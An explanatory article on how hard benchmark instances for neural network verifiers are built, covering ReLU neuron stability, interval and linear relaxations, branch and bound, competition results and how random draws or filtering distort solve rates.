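# Hard benchmark instances for neural network verifiers: how they are built and what the results show

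## What a neural network verifier does and what a benchmark asks of it

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network behaves as required on every input in a given set, or to find an input on which it does not. Ordinary testing runs the network on a sample of inputs and can miss failures on the rest. A proof covers the whole set, even if it contains infinitely many inputs. One long-standing test case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that issue collision-avoidance advice to aircraft. Engineers want to rule out certain wrong advice over whole ranges of distance, angle and speed. Image classifiers are also common test cases, and the usual concern is that a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice will change the label.

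Researchers compare verifiers by running them on shared collections of such problems, so the quality of the collection limits the quality of the comparison. Li and Nguyen write in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks* that many existing problems have become trivial, while the harder ones are often ones that no verifier can solve. Several groups have therefore begun to build hard problems on purpose. Understanding what makes a problem hard requires knowing what a verifier computes.

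### Instances, margins and answers

An instance is one network, one property and one time limit. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as one handwritten-digit classifier with 100 images to check. Both definitions come from the rules of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), which has taken place every year since 2020. The organisers run all the entrants' tools on rented machines of equal cost. The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,618 instances (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

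Most of the instances discussed below concern robustness. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, write such an instance as (f, x₀, y, B). Here f is the network, which turns an input into one score per class; x₀ is a particular input; y is its correct class; and B is the set of permitted changes. In the usual case B is a perturbation box, meaning all inputs within a distance ε of x₀ in every coordinate. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the box has 784 dimensions. The margin at an input x is the correct class's score minus the highest competing score:

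μ(x) = f_y(x) − max f_k(x), taken over all classes k other than y.

The network is robust on the box if the margin μ(x) is positive for every x in it. A verifier can settle the instance by showing that the smallest margin on the box is positive or by finding an input in the box where the margin is zero or less.

Verifiers answer SAT (satisfiable) or UNSAT (unsatisfiable), and the meanings are the reverse of what a newcomer expects. The verifier combines the network, the input set and the *negation* of the property into one set of constraints, then looks for an input that satisfies them all. SAT means that such an input exists, so there is a counterexample and the property fails. UNSAT means that none exists, so the property holds.

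Anyone can check a SAT answer by running the network on the counterexample. An UNSAT answer usually comes with nothing so easy to check, so trusting it depends on the verifier being sound, meaning that it never reports UNSAT when a counterexample exists. A verifier is complete if it can in principle decide every instance, given enough time. SuperSimple, a deliberately plain baseline in the 2026 competition, uses a method that is sound but not complete. It tries one attack, then computes bounds, and returns "unknown" if neither decides the instance. SobolBox, another entrant, samples the network's outputs, searches for their extremes, and reports UNSAT if the extremes it finds don't violate the property. Its own description in the competition report calls these UNSAT answers unsound, because a sample can miss the true extreme.

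### Stable and unstable neurons

The most common building block in these benchmarks is the ReLU neuron. It forms a weighted sum z of its inputs plus a constant, then outputs max(0, z). If z is positive, the neuron is active and passes z on unchanged; otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. In either state, the neuron is a linear function, which is easy to reason about. Verification becomes harder when the neuron is active for some inputs in the box and inactive for others.

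Li and Nguyen give an example with two inputs, x₁ between 1 and 4 and x₂ between 1 and 2, and three neurons in the first layer. The first neuron computes x₁ + x₂ + 1, which ranges from 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 to 4 + 2 + 1 = 7. The second has an input range of [−2.4, 2.4] and the third of [−2.5, 4.5]. The first neuron is stable because its range is entirely positive, so it is active on every permitted input. A verifier can replace it with its weighted sum without losing anything. The second and third neurons are unstable because their ranges include both negative and positive values, so some inputs may switch them on and others off. With two possible states each, they leave 2² = 4 combinations to consider.

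The definition refers to the *computed* range, which in deeper layers is approximate and may be wider than the range of values that actually occur. A neuron can then count as unstable even though it never switches, and a more precise calculation may show that it is stable.

### One small network from start to finish

Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, supply a network small enough to verify by hand. Its inputs are x₁ in [−1, 1] and x₂ in [0, 1]. It has two hidden neurons and one output:

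n₁ = ReLU(2x₁), n₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), output = −n₁ + n₂.

Both neurons are unstable, since 2x₁ runs from −2 to 2 and x₁ − x₂ from −2 to 1. Swisa and Katz ask whether the output can fall to −0.5 or lower.

Most strong verifiers begin with an attack because attacks take little compute. A projected gradient descent (PGD) attack starts from a point in the box, computes how the output responds to each input, takes a step toward a violation, and moves any coordinate that has left the box back to its edge. For example, an attack might start at (0.1, 0.5), where the output is −0.2 and raising x₁ lowers it. Raising x₁ by 0.2 leads to (0.3, 0.5), where the output is −0.6. This point is a counterexample, so the verifier returns SAT.

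The same attack fails if it starts at (−0.5, 0.5), even though counterexamples exist. Both neurons are inactive at that point, so the output is flat at zero and the gradient gives no direction in which to move. Trying many starting points helps, but a failed PGD attack does not prove that there are no counterexamples.

Asking whether the same network's output always stays below 0.6 gives the opposite answer, yes, because the output never exceeds zero. In robustness terms, we can treat 0.6 as the correct class's fixed score and the output as the score of its only competitor, so the margin is 0.6 minus the output. No attack can succeed, and the verifier has to establish a positive lower bound on the margin.

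The crudest way is interval bound propagation (IBP), which passes a lower and an upper limit for each neuron through the network and ignores how neurons depend on one another. It gives n₁ in [0, 2] and n₂ in [0, 1], so the output is at most 1 and the margin is at least −0.4. This negative bound is not a counterexample, because an output of 1 would need n₁ = 0 and n₂ = 1 at the same input, and no input gives both.

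Linear bound propagation keeps more information by bounding each neuron with linear functions of the input. For an unstable neuron with input range [l, u], the upper bound is the straight line that joins zero at l to u at u, and the lower bound can be any line through the origin with a slope between 0 and 1. For n₂ the upper line is (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/3. For n₁, a slope of 1/6 gives the lower bound x₁/3. Putting these together,

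output ≤ −x₁/3 + (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/3 = (2 − x₂)/3 ≤ 2/3.

The lower bound on the margin has risen from −0.4 to −0.067, but it is still not positive. CROWN is the best-known family of such methods. Its variant α-CROWN optimises the free slopes numerically. The choice of slope matters even in this example, where a slope of 0 for n₁ returns the bound on the output to 1.

Intervals and linear bounds are both relaxations. A relaxation is a larger, simpler set that contains every value the network can produce on the box and is easier to bound. A positive bound is therefore a proof, but a negative one may be due only to the extra values in the relaxation. The linear relaxation above treats the two neurons separately, so it permits n₁ = 0 and n₂ = 2/3 at the input (0, 0), where both are actually 0. A tighter relaxation would bound the output by 0 by using the convex hull of the neurons' joint behaviour,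 which is the smallest convex set containing every combination of values they can actually take. The difference between the bounds from the separate relaxation and the joint convex hull is called the convex-hull gap, and here it is 2/3.

The usual remedy is to split. Branch and bound divides the problem into cases, often by a neuron's state, and bounds each case until all are decided. Take n₁ first:

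- If n₁ is inactive, then x₁ ≤ 0. It follows that x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0, so n₂ is inactive as well, the output is exactly 0 and the margin is 0.6.
- If n₁ is active, then x₁ ≥ 0 and n₁ equals 2x₁ exactly. The input range of n₂ shrinks to [−1, 1], its upper line becomes (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, and the output is at most 1/2 − 3x₁/2 − x₂/2, which is never above 1/2. The margin is at least 0.1.

The margin is positive in both cases, which together cover the box, so the answer is UNSAT. Splitting made n₁ exact and tightened the range of its neighbour. Plain intervals would have given a lower bound of −0.4 in the active case, so the verifier would have had more work to do.

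The order of splitting also affects the cost. In Swisa and Katz's original question, splitting on n₁ disposes of the half with x₁ ≤ 0 immediately, because the output there is 0 and cannot reach −0.5. Splitting on n₂ first is less useful, since in the half where x₁ ≤ x₂ the state of n₁ remains open. (They say that it remains open in both halves, but where x₁ ≥ x₂ the limit x₂ ≥ 0 already forces n₁ to be active.)

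### Why the cases multiply, and what a timeout means

*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) explains that when Reluplex, an early verifier, splits a ReLU into its two cases, the whole problem is UNSAT if both cases are. A counterexample in one case refutes the property, but a proof has to rule out counterexamples in every case. Each additional unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so N unstable neurons have up to 2^N combinations of states, which is 1,024 for ten neurons and more than 10^15 for fifty. Verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, and no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

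The figure 2^N is an upper limit. Some combinations are impossible, such as n₂ active with n₁ inactive in the network above, and a good bound can close a case while many of its neurons are still unstable. Stable neurons need no split. *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification* (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) works through a network with four hidden neurons in which one output must always exceed the other. The first bounds leave all four neurons unstable, which makes 16 combinations, and show that the difference between the outputs is at least −0.1663. A more careful calculation, by linear programming, raises the lower end of one neuron's range from −0.16 to 0. That neuron is now stable, eight combinations remain, and the bound improves to −0.0942. The verifier then splits on another neuron. In the inactive case the bound rises to 0.0001, just above zero, which closes the case.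 In the active case it hardly moves, to −0.0941, and the verifier has to split again. Such uneven progress is normal, and it makes running time hard to predict from the size of the network.

A verifier that reaches its time limit has typically ruled out a counterexample in some cases but not in others. The remaining cases may be safe or may contain a counterexample that the attack missed. Troxell and colleagues ran three verifiers on the same small network, whose neurons raise their input to the tenth power instead of applying a ReLU. α,β-CROWN proved the network robust in 9.81 seconds and NeuralSAT in 39.08 seconds, while PyRAT reached its 360-second limit without an answer. All three checked the same property, so PyRAT's timeout reflects how its method performs on that instance. If all three had timed out, their results would not have shown whether the property held. That would require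 the ground truth, which is the correct answer to the instance, known independently of the verifiers under test.

### Families of verifiers

Troxell and colleagues sort verifiers by the kind of proof they construct. Relaxation-only methods, such as IBP and CROWN used alone, compute one bound for the whole box and stop. Branch-and-bound verifiers add the splitting described above, on either neuron states or input ranges. Satisfiability-style search treats each neuron's state as a true-or-false variable. When a partial choice of states is impossible, it records the conflict as a new constraint so that it doesn't try the same combination again. Reachable-set methods push a geometric description of the input set through the network layer by layer, then check whether the resulting output set touches the forbidden region.

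Working tools mix these ideas, and five of them recur in the experiments on hard instances:

- α,β-CROWN, from a team led at the University of Illinois, combines linear bound propagation on graphics processors with branch and bound.
- NeuralSAT, which Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *NeuralSAT*, describe, is a satisfiability-style search that uses linear programming and relaxations to test each partial choice of states; it splits input ranges when a network has few inputs and neurons when it has many.
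- Marabou, the successor of Reluplex, also reasons with logical constraints and can divide a problem into parts for separate solution.
- PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, propagates zonotopes, which are symmetrical shapes with flat sides that can follow some of the dependence between neurons, and adds branch and bound.
- nnenum, from Stony Brook University, computes reachable sets for ReLU networks, beginning with coarse approximations and splitting where they are too loose to decide the property.

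## Why random draws and typical networks can overstate verifier performance

The usual way to make a robustness benchmark is to take a trained network, draw test images at random, choose an ε and set a time limit. None of these steps ensures that the instances are hard. SuperSimple, the plain baseline in the 2026 competition, never splits a problem into cases, yet it solved 1,551 of the 3,373 instances in the regular track, which Ladner and colleagues describe as the benchmarks that at least half of the entrants voted to include. On a malware-classification benchmark it solved 149 of 150, one fewer than the overall winner, α,β-CROWN. Because a tool can solve such instances without the branch-and-bound search that sets the strongest tools apart, solving them is little evidence of how well that search works.

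Benchmarks also become easier over time. When researchers first tried to verify the ACAS Xu networks, the runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

### Small boxes leave most neurons stable

For a neuron in the first layer, the effect of box size is easy to calculate. Let z₀ be its weighted sum at the centre of the box, and let S be the sum of the absolute values of its weights. Moving every input by up to ε changes the weighted sum by at most εS, so the neuron's input range is

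[z₀ − εS, z₀ + εS].

The neuron is unstable only if εS exceeds |z₀|. With z₀ = 0.5 and S = 10, the neuron is stable at ε = 0.012, where its range is [0.38, 0.62], and unstable at ε = 0.2, where its range is [−1.5, 2.5]. Ranges in deeper layers depend on those in earlier ones, so they also narrow when ε shrinks. Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), in *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, point out that the number of unstable neurons limits the depth of the branch-and-bound tree. If the box is small enough, there may be no unstable neurons to split.

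König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, measured how much the choice of ε matters. The study gathered 79 image classifiers from the verification literature and drew 100 images for each. Two verifiers, nnenum and VeriNet, were run on the same 2,500 robustness problems on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with the same networks at two values of ε. With ε = 0.012, about three grey levels out of 255, they failed on 1,447 of their 5,000 combined attempts (29%). With ε = 0.2, they failed on 2,971 (59%). Unstable neurons probably explain only part of the increase, since each run had only 3 GB of memory and nnenum often ran out.

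For the same reason, the number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. VGGNet16, the largest network in the 2026 competition, has 138 million parameters, yet α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. These range from changes to one pixel to changes to all 150,528. MetaRoom, a camera-movement benchmark, allows shifts as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, and eight tools solved at least 90 of its 100 instances.

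### Many false properties fall to an attack

Attacks are good at finding counterexamples. In the regular track, SuperSimple's simple attack found 1,007 counterexamples on SAT instances, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN. On UNSAT instances, its single round of bounds produced only 544 proofs, about a quarter of α,β-CROWN's 1,982.

The effect is large in safeNLP, a sentence-classification benchmark that supplies nearly a third of the regular track's instances. Its proposers drew 1,080 properties at random, of which 662 were false. SuperSimple's attack found counterexamples to all 662, so the tool's solve rate was 76% even though it proved only 161 of the 418 true properties.

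A solve rate that combines SAT answers (counterexamples) and UNSAT answers (proofs of robustness) can mislead, as König's results show. On ReLU networks at ε = 0.012, at least one of three verifiers running on graphics processors solved 92% of the MNIST instances and 95% of the instances on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Nearly all the solved MNIST instances were UNSAT (2,180 of 2,308), while nearly all the solved CIFAR-10 instances were SAT (2,262 of 2,364). All three verifiers agreed on an answer for 1,048 CIFAR-10 instances, and none of those answers was a proof of robustness. Software errors account for some of the missing proofs, but the 95% still mostly measures success at finding counterexamples, so König repeated the analysis with only UNSAT answers counted as solved.

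### A benchmark made at random

TLL Verify Bench, which James Ferlez of the University of California, Irvine, proposed, has random networks as well as random properties. TLL stands for two-level lattice. Such a network computes several linear functions of its input, takes the minimum within each of several groups, and outputs the largest of those minima:

f(x) = max over groups j of ( min over i in group j of ℓᵢ(x) ).

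Ferlez wrote these networks as ordinary ReLU networks so that general-purpose verifiers could read them. Each has two inputs, both between −2 and 2, and one output. The property compares that output with a random threshold, and the direction of the inequality is also random. Ferlez used sampled outputs to make the threshold about equally likely to fall inside or outside the network's output range.

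This recipe produces more SAT instances than UNSAT ones. If the threshold lies inside the output range, some inputs give outputs above it and others below, so the property fails whichever direction is chosen. If the threshold lies outside the range, the property holds at every input in one direction and fails at every input in the other. Each case has probability 1/2, so the probability of a SAT instance is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. In the quarter of all instances where the property fails at every input, a verifier can find a counterexample by running the network once on any input.

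The recipe predicts about 24 SAT and 8 UNSAT instances out of 32, but the 2026 competition had 12 SAT and 20 UNSAT, so the sampling must have differed considerably from the idealised version. The tool n2v found all 12 counterexamples but proved none of the UNSAT instances, for a solve rate of 37.5%. With 24 SAT instances, finding every counterexample and proving nothing would have given it a solve rate of 75%.

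Low dimension also makes these instances easier. They have only two inputs, so samples can cover the input square densely. SobolBox, which bases its UNSAT answers on sampling rather than proof, gave the accepted answer on all 32. Across the regular track, 203 of its 204 accepted UNSAT answers came from benchmarks with five inputs or fewer. It was also penalized twice for wrong answers on one of those benchmarks, which involves image generation and has five inputs. Random construction does not necessarily produce easy instances, however, and the competition also includes networks that encode random logic formulas with known answers.

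### Networks trained to be verifiable

Some networks are easy to verify because their developers trained them to be. In interval-bound training, each step passes the whole perturbation box through the network by IBP and computes the loss for the worst case the resulting intervals allow, with the correct class at its lower limit and every other class at its upper limit. Reducing this loss pushes the network towards weights for which even IBP's loose bounds give a positive margin. ReLU-stability training adds a penalty for unstable neurons, whose lower and upper limits have opposite signs, so that the verifier has fewer of them to split.

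Training a network to optimise provable bounds can raise a verifier's solve rate without any change to the verifier. Networks trained this way are common in test collections, and they made up 15 of the 79 classifiers that König collected. A high solve rate on them matters to anyone willing to train a network this way, but it doesn't carry over to networks trained only for accuracy.

Training for verifiability doesn't remove the hard cases either. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen, who also wrote SuperSimple, trained six classifiers with MTL-IBP, which blends the loss on attacked images with the interval-bound loss. Kaulen then ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each network, for up to 1,000 seconds per image. In the table of results, standard accuracy is the share of images the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy is the share for which the verifier also proved robustness.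 CNN-7 is a convolutional network, and TinyImageNet is a set of photographs in 200 classes.

| Network | Images | ε | Timeout rate | Timeouts | Certified accuracy | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide CNN-7 | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 14.33% | 1,433 | 60.28% | 85.37% |
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 6.58% | 658 | 66.04% | 83.54% |
| Wide CNN-7 | TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 4.01% | 401 | 28.35% | 41.89% |
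| CNN-7 | TinyImageNet | 1/255 | 2.36% | 236 | 27.81% | 41.21% |
| CNN-7 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.34% | 134 | 35.49% | 57.19% |
| Wide CNN-7 | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 1.32% | 132 | 34.60% | 57.74% |

Of the 60,000 properties, 2,994 (4.99%) timed out. The verifier therefore settled about 95% of its instances, but this average hides large differences between networks. Nearly half of the timeouts came from a single network, the wide CNN-7 at ε = 2/255, whose timeout rate was eleven times that of the wide CNN-7 at 8/255. The larger box produced fewer timeouts, probably because training for a larger box has to keep the interval bounds tighter. This training also lowers accuracy, from about 84% to 57%.

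The denominator also includes images that the networks misclassify. When the property requires the true label, a misclassified image already violates it at the centre of the box, so the verifier doesn't need to search for a counterexample. Based on the accuracies in the table, this applies to about 23,300 of the 60,000 properties. Among correctly classified images, the timeout rate is about 8% overall and 17% for the wide network at 2/255.

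These timeouts make it unclear which of two networks is more robust. At ε = 2/255, α,β-CROWN proved CNN-7 robust on 66.04% of the images, and the figure would be 72.62% if every timed-out property were true. For the wide version, the corresponding figures are 60.28% and 74.61%. The ranges overlap, so the wide network could be more robust than CNN-7 despite its lower certified accuracy. Finding out would take a lot more computing time, since the 2,994 timeouts had already used more than 830 hours.

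Kaulen built the Challenging Certified Training benchmark from these runs by sampling ten properties per network: two that α,β-CROWN had solved within 10 seconds, two that took 10 to 100 seconds, three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds, and three that timed out. Timeouts therefore made up 18 of the 60 instances, or 30%, compared with 5% of the original runs. In the competition, where the time limit averaged six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60, or 63%. Vibecheck, which its developers at Stony Brook built with an AI coding assistant, solved 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple proved no properties, but its attack found 11 counterexamples, as many as any other tool.

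The 95% and the 63% describe the same verifier on the same six networks. The shorter time limit explains part of the difference, and the choice of instances probably explains most of it. The 63% can't serve as an estimate for ordinary test images, because three instances represent 1,433 timeouts on one network while another three represent 132 on another. Estimating a population rate would require weighting each instance by the size of the group it came from.

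### What filtering does to a benchmark

A more common remedy is to discard the easy instances. The α,β-CROWN team did this for two image benchmarks that remain in the competition. CIFAR100 uses two large networks that sort photographs into 100 classes. The team drew test images at random and discarded those that plain CROWN could prove robust. CROWN was a natural choice of filter because it had been used in training the networks. ViT uses two small vision transformers, networks whose attention layers contain operations that are harder to bound than a ReLU. The team discarded instances that a CROWN-like method could prove, as well as those that a PGD attack could falsify using 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points. It then kept 100 instances per network.

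The filter worked as intended on CIFAR100. SuperSimple proved none of the 200 instances there, even with α-CROWN's tighter bounds, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. The remaining solve rate, however, describes no population that anyone would meet in practice. Suppose the filter removes a share q of the original draw, all of it easy, and a tool solves a share s of what is left. Its solve rate on the original draw would have been

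q + (1 − q)s.

α,β-CROWN solved 61.5% of the ViT instances. Its rate on the full draw would have been 69% if the filter had removed 20% of the draw, and 92% if it had removed 80%. The competition report does not include the share removed.

Filtering by one tool's results also distorts comparisons with that tool. Suppose two verifiers each solve 90 of 100 instances and fail on different ones. On a benchmark made only of the first tool's failures, the first would score 0 out of 10 and the second 10 out of 10. Choosing by the second tool's failures would reverse the result. A milder form of this bias occurs whenever tools have different strengths, as verifiers do. Removing every instance that CROWN can prove lowers the scores of verifiers that start with CROWN bounds and helps any tool that would have failed on those instances.

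The selection of instances in Challenging Certified Training both hurts and helps α,β-CROWN. The 18 timeouts hurt it because it had already failed on them with a longer time limit. The other 42 instances help it because it had already solved them, while no other verifier was guaranteed instances it could solve. α,β-CROWN still came first, but the size of its lead depends partly on how many instances Kaulen took from each group.

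Removing SAT instances also hides unsound verifiers. If a benchmark contains no false properties, a program that always answers UNSAT gets full marks. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer, but when tools disagree, it accepts SAT only if one of them produces a valid counterexample. No tool produced one on ViT in 2026. ACT, from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 instances, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN and 111 for Vibecheck, and received the maximum score. Those answers may be correct, but ACT received ten penalties on other benchmarks and proved only 35 instances on CIFAR100. The ViT results are not enough to determine whether its method is better or faulty. The α,β-CROWN team warns in its description of ViT that the filtered version may not reveal soundness problems.

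There is a precedent on this benchmark. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) record in a footnote to *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that the α,β-CROWN team found Marabou's competition version unsound on ViT. Marabou translated the problem for Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, which could report that no solution existed when there should have been one.

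For CIFAR100, the team kept some false properties, about 18% of the total, to catch unsound tools. This is better than keeping none, but the test is weak. SuperSimple's attack found 33 counterexamples there, and no tool found more. A verifier that attacks first will answer SAT on these instances before its bounding code runs, so an error in that code can go unnoticed. Catching such an error requires instances with counterexamples that attacks usually miss.

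### Who proposes the benchmarks

The α,β-CROWN team proposed, alone or with others, seven of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 regular track, including ViT and CIFAR100. At least 13 of the 24 came from people who had also entered a tool. Entrants vote on which benchmarks go into the regular track, and proposers set the time limits.

The scores don't show teams doing best on their own benchmarks, as they would with a simple home advantage. α,β-CROWN received the full 100 points on 21 of the 24 benchmarks, and its own team had proposed the other three. The CORA team came eighth on the benchmark that shares its tool's name.

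The influence more likely comes from which benchmarks get proposed. Tool developers know which networks current verifiers can handle, and they adapt their proposals to suit. The α,β-CROWN team made its vision transformers shallow and narrow because full-sized ones are so hard to verify, and it replaced the main part of an object detector with a much smaller network. For a benchmark on the stability of a flying robot's controller, it modeled the robot's motion with a ReLU network to avoid other nonlinear functions. These choices are reasonable for a competition that needs some solvable instances, but they mean that a high score applies to problems that people had already simplified with verifiers in mind.

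Developers can tune their tools to the benchmarks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) sets out rules that require entrants to fix their settings before the final test sets become public. This prevents tuning to particular test images, but not to a known family of networks. König instead ran every verifier with its default settings to see what an ordinary user would get. Several tools returned errors on instances from hundreds of networks that they should have been able to read.

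### When typical instances are too hard

An ordinary benchmark can also make verifiers look worse than they are. The competition's traffic-sign benchmark takes three random images for each of three networks and tests five box sizes, from 1 to 15 grey levels. The networks restrict most of their weights to −1 or 1, which saves computing power but makes them hard to bound. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, and no tool proved any property. The benchmark therefore can't be used to compare how well the tools prove robustness on such networks.

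Verifiers can also solve few instances because their software doesn't support a network's structure. In König's study, five verifiers running on CPUs together solved only 972 of the 2,500 CIFAR-10 instances on ReLU networks. Most of the failures were errors about the network's structure or had no stated cause, so the count understates what the underlying methods could do.

Instances that are too hard separate tools no better than instances that are too easy. The early-termination experiments by Kaulen and colleagues include benchmarks at both extremes. They ran α,β-CROWN alongside VeriNet and Oval, two other branch-and-bound verifiers:

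| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN solved | VeriNet solved | Oval solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv Small | 980 | 979 | 931 | 958 |
| 5 100 | 960 | 868 | 580 | 430 |
| Marabou | 500 | 193 | 176 | 187 |

On Conv Small, every tool solved at least 95% of the instances, and α,β-CROWN averaged less than five seconds per instance. On the Marabou benchmark, every tool failed on more than 60% of the instances, and the best and worst tools were only 17 instances apart. On the benchmark of intermediate difficulty, they were 438 instances apart, and α,β-CROWN solved about twice as many as Oval. A developer comparing these tools on only Conv Small or only the Marabou benchmark would have concluded that they were nearly equal.

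## How relaxing neurons one at a time loses information

To distinguish between verifiers, a benchmark needs instances where the first bounds are too loose to prove the property but further computation can still decide it. The bounds are loose because of the width of each unstable neuron's input range and the dependence between neurons. Most fast verifiers compute the ranges carefully but discard much of the dependence.

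### The triangle around one neuron

Consider a ReLU neuron with weighted sum z and output y = max(0, z), where z lies in [l, u], l is negative and u is positive. On a graph of y against z, the neuron follows a bent line from (l, 0) along the axis to (0, 0) and then up to (u, u). Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, replaced the bent line with three linear inequalities:

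- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The lower bounds hold because the output is never negative and never smaller than the weighted sum. The upper bound is the same line that linear bound propagation uses. Together the inequalities enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which gives the triangle relaxation its name.

The side along the horizontal axis has length |l|, and the opposite corner is at height u, so the area of the triangle is |l|u/2. The vertical error is largest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 and the upper line reaches

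u(0 − l)/(u − l) = |l|u/(u + |l|).

For the range [−1.5, 2.5], the area is 1.875 and the largest error is about 0.94. Both the width of the range and the position of zero within it matter. The ranges [−2, 2] and [−0.1, 3.9] are equally wide, but the largest error is 1 for the first and less than 0.1 for the second. For a given width, the largest error is greatest when the range is centred on zero, where it equals a quarter of the width.

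The triangle is the smallest convex set that is sound for one neuron considered alone. Its three corners lie on the neuron's true graph, and a convex set contains every straight segment between two of its points, so any convex set that contains the graph must contain the whole triangle.

Linear bound propagation is looser still, because it uses one lower line where the triangle has two. For the range [−1, 1], this doubles the enclosed area from 1/2 to 1, whatever the line's slope. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a neuron's relaxation error as the area between the linear bounds and the ReLU. Splitting on the neuron removes that error.

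### Two neurons that read the same input

The triangle is the best description of one neuron, but two such triangles can be a poor description of two neurons. Let t lie in [−1, 1], and let

a = ReLU(t), b = ReLU(−t).

At t = 0.4, a is 0.4 and b is 0. At t = −0.4, a is 0 and b is 0.4. In every case a − b = t, so e = a − b − t is zero. A ReLU network can compute e by carrying t forward as ReLU(t + 1) − 1, which is exact because t + 1 is never negative.

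Separate triangles give the following limits:

- max(0, t) ≤ a ≤ (1 + t)/2
- max(0, −t) ≤ b ≤ (1 − t)/2

At t = 0, each output can be anything from 0 to 1/2. Choosing a = 0 and b = 1/2 gives e = −1/2, although the true value is 0. No other t gives a lower value, because the minimum of e over the triangles at a given t is −(1 − |t|)/2.

The error arises because the separate triangles allow b to take an average value at t = 0 while a keeps its true output. The value b = 1/2 is the average of b's true outputs at t = −1 and t = 1, which are 1 and 0. Averaging a over the same two inputs would also give 1/2, and e would be 0.

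Each point in the convex hull of the joint behaviour averages t, a and b with the same weights. The hull is a flat triangle with corners (t, a, b) = (−1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), described by the constraints a − b = t, a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and a + b ≤ 1. It therefore gives e = 0, and the convex-hull gap is 1/2. The triangle has zero volume, compared with 1/6 for the separate relaxation.

### From one pair to a million cases

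The e values of k independent pairs, each with its own input tᵢ in [−1, 1], always sum to zero. Suppose a verifier has to prove that the sum exceeds −1/4. This is true by a margin of 1/4, but relaxing each neuron with its own triangle gives a lower bound of only −k/2.

Splitting on a₁ removes the relaxation error from the first pair. In the active case, t₁ ≥ 0, so a₁ = t₁. If the verifier recomputes the ranges, it gets [−1, 0] for −t₁, so b₁ is stable and equal to zero, and the pair contributes exactly 0. The inactive case works the same way, with a₁ = 0 and b₁ = −t₁. One split therefore raises the bound by 1/2 in both cases.

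With m pairs unsplit, the bound is −m/2. Even one unsplit pair leaves it at −1/2, below the required −1/4, so the verifier can't close any case until it has split every pair. This produces 2^k final cases, or 1,024 for k = 10 and 1,048,576 for k = 20. Including intermediate cases, the verifier computes 2,097,151 bounds for k = 20. If it didn't recompute ranges, it would also have to split on each b, producing up to 4^k cases, or about a trillion for k = 20.

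A better splitting order can't help, because the pairs are identical and independent. Dividing the input ranges instead doesn't help either, because any undivided tᵢ still contributes −1/2. Adding the constraint aᵢ − bᵢ = tᵢ for each of the k pairs gives a total of 0 from the verifier's first bound, with no splitting.

The mirrored pairs are artificial, and a program written to look for them would find them immediately. Trained networks probably contain few exact mirror pairs, but neurons in the same layer usually share inputs, so weaker forms of the same dependence are common. Some benchmarks are built to exploit these weaker forms.

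### The convex relaxation barrier

By 2019, researchers had proposed many ways to relax neurons separately, and it was unclear whether a better one would make the bounds tight. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) put these methods into one framework. A method in the framework keeps each layer's weighted sums exact and encloses each activation function between a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound. CROWN and several methods based on zonotopes fit this description. For ReLU networks, the tightest choice is the triangle relaxation on every neuron.

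Other verifiers of the time worked on the dual problem. They adjusted a multiplier on each constraint, and any setting of the multipliers gives a valid bound. Salman and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, even the dual of the unrelaxed problem gives no better bound than the best relaxation in their framework. They called this shared limit the convex relaxation barrier.

To measure how much the barrier matters in practice, they computed the best bound directly. Their program, LP-ALL, solved linear programs for the lower and upper limits of every neuron, layer by layer, and then one more for each competing class. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 CPU nodes and used more than 22 CPU-years.

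One experiment bounded the robust error, which is the share of test images that the network misclassifies after some permitted change. A PGD attack gives a lower bound, because it finds actual failures. A verifier gives an upper bound, because it has to count every image that it can't prove robust. An exact solver, with a limit of one hour, narrowed down the true value. These results are for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons each:

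| Training | ε | PGD attack: at least | Exact solver | LP-ALL: at most | Fast greedy method: at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| On attacked images | 0.05 | 6.06% | 6.11–11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
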